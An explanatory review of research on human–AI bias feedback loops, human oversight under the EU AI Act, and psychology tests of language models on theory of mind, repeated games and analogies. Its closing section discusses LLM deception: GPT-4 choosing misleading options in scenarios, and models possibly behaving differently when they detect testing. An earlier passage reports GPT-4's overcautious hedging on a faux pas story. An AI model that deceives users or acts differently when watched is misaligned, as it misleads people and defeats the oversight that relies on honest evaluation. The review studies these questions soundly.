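| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
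|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label had a large effect on whether people gave way when they disagreed. The answers themselves also affected how much bias people learned, probably because the network's answers were more biased and more consistent, and so easier to learn from. Unlike in the empathy studies, people here seem to have taken the AI label as a sign of competence.

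People learn good habits from AI in the same way. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points on average raised their estimates by only about 2 points, or about 5 in a longer follow-up. Participants believed that the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the two effects were equally large.

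The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, to produce 100 pictures of a "financial manager", of which 85% showed White men. Asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. Choices of the Asian woman fell from 20.2% to 17.1%, and choices of the other four faces fell by about a percentage point or less. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead picked the White man 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% after. The effect is significant, but only 50 people saw the pictures, and they answered shortly afterwards. Some may have taken the pictures as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

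### Does the bias snowball?

Glickman and Sharot describe "a snowball effect where small errors in judgement escalate into much larger ones". Such an effect requires repeated rounds, but the experiment had only one. They did not train a second network on responses from the newly biased people or retrain Stable Diffusion on anything its viewers did.

The claim is still plausible. A bias of 3 points in the first group became 15 in the network and 11 in the last block of the third group, so a second network would have started from more biased data than the first. But the bias could also shrink. People doing the task alone corrected themselves, with the first group's "more sad" answers falling from 57% in the first block to 52% in the rest. Real training data also come from many people who haven't used the biased system. How much a second round would change the bias is unknown. Glickman and Sharot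 leave the question of how long the bias lasts to further research.

Other studies support parts of the chain. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (August 2026) found that GPT-4o and other LLMs were more biased than people when judging competence from faces, so the exaggeration isn't limited to small networks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (April 2026) comes closest to replicating the human part. Participants classified tissue samples with an AI that was wrong about one kind of sample, then continued without it so the experimenters could see whether they kept making its mistakes. According to the paper's full title, warning people about AI error "mitigates human acquisition of AI bias".

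Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, showed that the influence can also reduce a bias. In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with advice that they believed came from an AI. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed their initial bias. The reinforcing advice had more influence. In the second experiment it passed on 46% of its bias, compared with 29% for the contradicting advice. When GPT-3.5 wrote the advice as short descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was no longer significant. The advice stayed on the screen while people chose, so Allan and colleagues measured how far people followed it. They didn't test, as the face experiment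 did, whether people's own judgement had changed.

Research on chatbots and mental health also discusses the feedback loop. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, cite Glickman and Sharot as empirical evidence for such loops, though the main experiments in that study involved no chatbot. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, more carefully describe the existing evidence as coming from "non-chatbot" systems. They simulated 300 conversations between one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing the chatbot, and paranoia spread in both directions. Their simulation included the repeated exchanges missing from the face experiment, but it had no human participants.

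### What a human check can do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system's output or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

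The two papers point to different weaknesses in this kind of rule. In the meta-analysis, when the AI was better than the human, giving the human the final say usually made the result less accurate. In the dot experiment, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had affected them, so knowing about automation bias may not help an overseer notice it in a particular case. The warning study is more encouraging on this point.

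The usual reply is that oversight isn't only about accuracy. Under Article 14, its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone has to answer for a decision to deny a loan, and the applicant needs someone to appeal to. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation, and in those cases they consider augmentation the right measure. They add that a human may be worth including to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. In an interview study summarized in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, clinicians regarded the power to override an AI as a non-negotiable safety feature.

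This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that they will catch the errors. A reviewer who approves nearly everything can be named as responsible for a decision but gives little protection to the person it affects. Researchers can measure whether reviewers prevent serious errors, but most of the experiments in the meta-analysis measured only overall accuracy.

The problem grows as AI overtakes people on more tasks, because those tasks move from the +0.46 row of the table to the −0.54 row. Researchers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, already use the meta-analysis to make this point, as *Confirmation bias* does. In an invented example, an AI is right 99% of the time and a person 90%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 cases, only the AI will be right in about 99 and only the person in about 9. A person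 who overrides the AI whenever they disagree lowers the accuracy from 99% to 90%.

But those 108 cases contain 9 of the AI's 10 errors. A team that investigated each disagreement, instead of automatically accepting the human's answer, would find nearly all of the errors by re-examining about a tenth of the cases. This only works if people judge each case before they see the AI's answer. They also have to keep their own judgement, which participants in the face experiment began to lose within 300 trials. A reviewer who has learned the AI's mistakes will agree with it when it makes them, so those errors won't show up as disagreements.

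## Testing language models with psychology experiments

*Nature Human Behaviour* has published studies in which researchers give psychological tests to language models and compare their answers with people's. People cite these studies to claim that a model gives human-like answers, that it reaches them as people do, and that it can stand in for human participants. These claims need different evidence, and test scores are direct evidence only about the first.

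### Five tests of theory of mind

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model LLaMA2-70B. In the best known, the false belief test, the test taker must predict where a person will look for an object that someone else moved while that person was out of the room. The others cover irony, hints, faux pas (tactless remarks made in ignorance) and "strange stories" about subtler matters such as misdirection.

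Each model took each test 15 times, always in a new chat, so that nothing carried over. About 50 people took each test, and the follow-up experiments brought the human total to 1,907. Four of the tests were already public, so their answers might have been in the models' training data. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new items with the same logic but different details, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals.

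| Test | GPT-4 compared with people | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same (nearly all correct) | Same | Same |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

GPT-4's lead was clear on the strange stories but only just significant on irony and hints (P = 0.040 for both).

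Earlier researchers had found that GPT models fail false belief tests when small details change, for example when the container holding the object is transparent. Strachan and colleagues found the same, but they also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Without that comparison, the models' errors would have looked like proof that they lack something all humans have.

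### The curtains story

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round and says that the curtains are horrible and that she hopes Jill will get new ones. Test-takers must judge whether anybody said something they shouldn't have, and then whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer to the last question is no.

GPT-4 recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but it usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The model might be unable to infer what Lisa knew ("failure of inference"). It might generate the right explanation but be unable to rank it above the others ("Buridan's ass", named after the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay). Or it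 might rank the right explanation highest but not commit to it ("hyperconservatism").

To decide between these explanations, Strachan and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know. It now gave the expected answer every time, which supports hyperconservatism. They suspect that training meant to stop the model from making things up also made it overcautious here, but they couldn't check because the model is closed. GPT-4's original answer is defensible, since the story doesn't say what Lisa knew. The test counts that answer as an error because people readily infer it.

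The correct answer for every faux pas story was that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always answered "didn't know" would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, where the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that they did, or neither. People and GPT-4 both changed their answers to fit the version, and GPT-4 answered that it was unsure in 42 of 90 neutral cases.

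LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ significantly between the neutral stories and those in which the speaker evidently knew, and it reported an offensive remark in every story. Its better-than-human score on the original test therefore probably came from a bias towards assuming that the speaker didn't know. The bias wasn't total, since it answered "didn't know" more often in the real faux pas stories.

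These results are for the 2023 version of GPT-4. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, January 2026) used harder questions about nested mental states, such as what I think you believe she knows. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at six levels of nesting. Even that paper tested models that are now several generations old, so published scores are little help in identifying where current models fail, if they still do.

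### Predicting a partner and acting on it

People use theory of mind to decide what to do. Strachan and colleagues point to evidence that GPT models reason well about beliefs but struggle to turn that reasoning into decisions. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when five LLMs played 1,224 games of ten rounds each. GPT-4 had the best overall score. The team then looked closely at two games.

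Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Against an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it also earned more points, since always defecting against this opponent earns 90 points over the nine remaining rounds and always cooperating earns 72. When they told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

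In the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game, two players score only if they pick the same option, which gives 10 points to the player who prefers it and 7 to the other. People often settle into taking turns. GPT-4 kept picking its own preferred option even when its partner took turns, which earns 50 points over ten rounds instead of the 85 it would earn by taking turns too. When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round on. Asking it for a prediction before each choice improved its coordination, including with human players, who also became more likely to think they were playing a person.

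Not all LLMs play this way. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) reports that three models were more cooperative overall than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and criticises earlier work for using games with only a few rounds.

### Analogies with a scrambled alphabet

The journal's most disputed test of model reasoning concerns analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which the journal published in 2023, gave GPT-3 problems like this one without any worked examples:

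a b c d → a b c e
i j k l → ?

The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m. Harder versions reverse the order, double the letters or replace them with words such as "cold cool warm". GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 76% higher than those of 57 students (CI 34% to 131%), and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as they did. It also scored higher than students on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with the last number missing. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies that were new to it.

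Critics replied that GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet, and perhaps similar puzzles, many times. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and made the letters move two places instead of one:

x y l k → x y l b
t n j r → ?

The answer is t n j a. The 121 students they tested did about as well on these problems as on the ordinary ones, but GPT-3 fell below 10% on four of the six problem types. Its performance held up on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the problem.

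Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested more variations:

| Problems | People | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, ordinary and altered alphabets together | 75.4% | 48.8% | 45.2% |
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | not tested | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, gap in a random position | 77.1% | not tested | 47.7% |
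| Digit matrices, symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | not tested | 79.2% |

On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet changed. Scores were low on the hardest letter strings, at 26% for people and 20% for GPT-4. In the matrices, replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's score, but moving the gap lowered it by 33 points, even though GPT-4 could identify where the gap was.

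Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the scrambled alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. With code, it solved 70 of 120 problems, about as well as people and significantly better than without code. Of its 50 errors, 23 followed a different but valid rule, a similar rate to people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Webb and colleagues concede that people don't need code for these problems.

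The reply makes a good case that GPT-4 could find the rule in a scrambled-alphabet problem, but it is a less convincing defence of the original claim. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, which is most of the counting their simplest problems need. Difficulty with counting also doesn't explain why moving the gap in a matrix lowered GPT-4's performance so much. These models could probably reason by analogy, but did so unreliably when the format was unfamiliar.

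*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites the old scores as evidence about language models. Meanwhile, according to *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), even two small open models largely solve simple next-letter problems in the ordinary alphabet after seeing two examples, though they do worse at moving a letter backwards.

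Most of the newer evidence comes from puzzles with coloured grids, where the solver sees a few grids before and after a change and must apply the same change to another. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 480 such tasks. The model got 77% right when given the grids as text, while people, who saw pictures, got 73%.

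### How the answers come about

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for reasons the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because about 19% of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

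The gap reversed when the tasks were shown as pictures. With code to help it read the images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40% of tasks but produced the right grid in only 29%. Accuracy alone would therefore have underrated the model's grasp of the concepts with pictures and overrated it in the other format.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, each with ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models tested, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model applied the right rule perfectly whenever it had it, and otherwise got every grid wrong, the two figures would be about equal. If it had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would complete about 1% of the puzzles. The models therefore seem to have used rules that often worked but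 failed on some grids, or to have made mistakes in applying the right rules. These models are fairly small and well behind the best available, so the figures don't show a limit of current AI.

Other studies examine what happens inside the models. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues, including Webb, found that the open model Llama3-70B continues a pattern like "dog cup dog" in three steps. Early parts of the network turn the words into something like the variables A B A, middle parts work out which variable comes next, and late parts retrieve the word that variable stands for. This is good evidence against pure memorisation, at least for rules of this type.

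A model could get the same score using simple statistics instead of such a mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules solved it with simple statistics at first, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after more training.

Even if a model uses a symbolic mechanism, people may not use the same one. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out that a system can reach human-like judgements through entirely non-human internal representations. Some researchers had reported that models write more reasoning text on problems that take people longer, and took this as a sign that the two reason alike. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning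 alignment*, object that this assumes the correlation is causal. Hard problems could slow down people and models for different reasons.

Some language tests may also fail to measure what psychologists intended, in people or in machines. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) warn that word statistics alone can sometimes predict the right answer, much as "sugar" is easy to predict after "cream and". The new items of Strachan and colleagues rule out memorised answers, but a model might still answer them using familiar patterns of wording.

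### Models in place of participants

A model that predicts people's answers well enough could be a useful substitute for human participants, even if it doesn't think as they do. *The AI interviewer* describes two attempts to build such models. In one, researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents reproduced their interviewees' answers to a large social survey nearly as reliably as the interviewees themselves did two weeks later. In the other, researchers trained a model called Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million human choices from 160 experiments.

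Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that the effects an LLM predicted for 70 experiments correlated strongly with the actual effects (r = 0.85). Such predictions would help a researcher choose which of twenty messages to test. But a correlation does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, and r would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly twice the true effect. It also concerns differences between groups, so it does not measure whether the simulated individuals vary as real people do.

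Research with Psych-201, a later collection of the same kind, found that post-training, which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, weakens the model's ability to simulate people. The curtains story may be a small example, if post-training made GPT-4 refuse to guess where most people guess without noticing. The finding also means that a newer and more capable assistant won't necessarily be a better simulated participant.

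In February 2026, Hullman and colleagues described when simulated participants can support valid conclusions. For exploratory work, such as trying out a questionnaire, a reasonably good simulation may be enough. To confirm a claim about people, researchers need human data alongside the simulation and a statistical correction for the difference between the two.

In an invented example of such a correction, an LLM simulates 10,000 participants, and a message changes their simulated opinions by 8 points. The message changes the opinions of 500 real people by 5 points, but simulations of those people give 7. The simulation is 2 points too high for these 500, so the corrected estimate is 8 − 2 = 6. This works only if the 500 resemble the population in question. If the LLM's errors vary a lot from person to person, the correction will be so uncertain that the simulation adds little to the 500 real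 answers.

Testing the model on earlier experiments can't fully replace this step, because the model may be badly wrong about the subject of a new experiment. Simulation is also least trustworthy for groups and questions that researchers have rarely studied, which is where it would save the most effort.

### From theory of mind to deception

To deceive someone, it helps to know what they believe and what would change their mind. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the games study, states that theory of mind underlies everything "from benevolent teaching to malevolent deception". The test results are relevant to AI risk because there would be little reason to worry about models planning to create false beliefs if they couldn't keep track of them.

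Thilo Hagendorff extended the argument in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), published in *PNAS*. He gave models written scenarios, such as one about keeping a valuable object from a burglar, and GPT-4 chose the misleading option in 99% of the simple ones. This shows that GPT-4 could work out which statement would create a false belief. But most people would also lie to a burglar, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would mislead a user who had asked an honest question.

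Strachan and colleagues' tests can't measure a disposition to deceive, meaning a tendency to deceive when it would serve some goal and honesty is possible. The questions are about characters in a story, no goal of the model's depends on what those characters believe, and the correct answers are true statements about them. A nurse who notices that a patient has misunderstood the instructions uses the same skill as a fraudster, so both would get the same score.

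The games show that a model does not always use the abilities it has. GPT-4 could predict its partner's next move without acting on the prediction, and a single sentence about mistakes made it cooperate again. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* similarly describes a model's behaviour as largely shaped by its context, including its assigned role and task. Answers collected under one set of instructions are therefore weak evidence of what the model will do in a different role.

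A poor score isn't reassuring either. GPT-4 failed the faux pas test when asked whether a character in the story knew something, but passed when asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know. A safety team that took the first result as proof that GPT-4 couldn't work out what people know would have been wrong.

The link to manipulation is even weaker, at least for the persuasion researchers have measured. Personalization added very little in the largest persuasion experiment, so these models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from understanding the listener's mind in detail.

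Researchers would get better evidence of a disposition by giving a model a task in which deception would help, without suggesting deception, and then comparing what the model reports with what it did. They would have to repeat this across many roles and instructions, and check whether the model behaves differently when it can detect that it's being tested.
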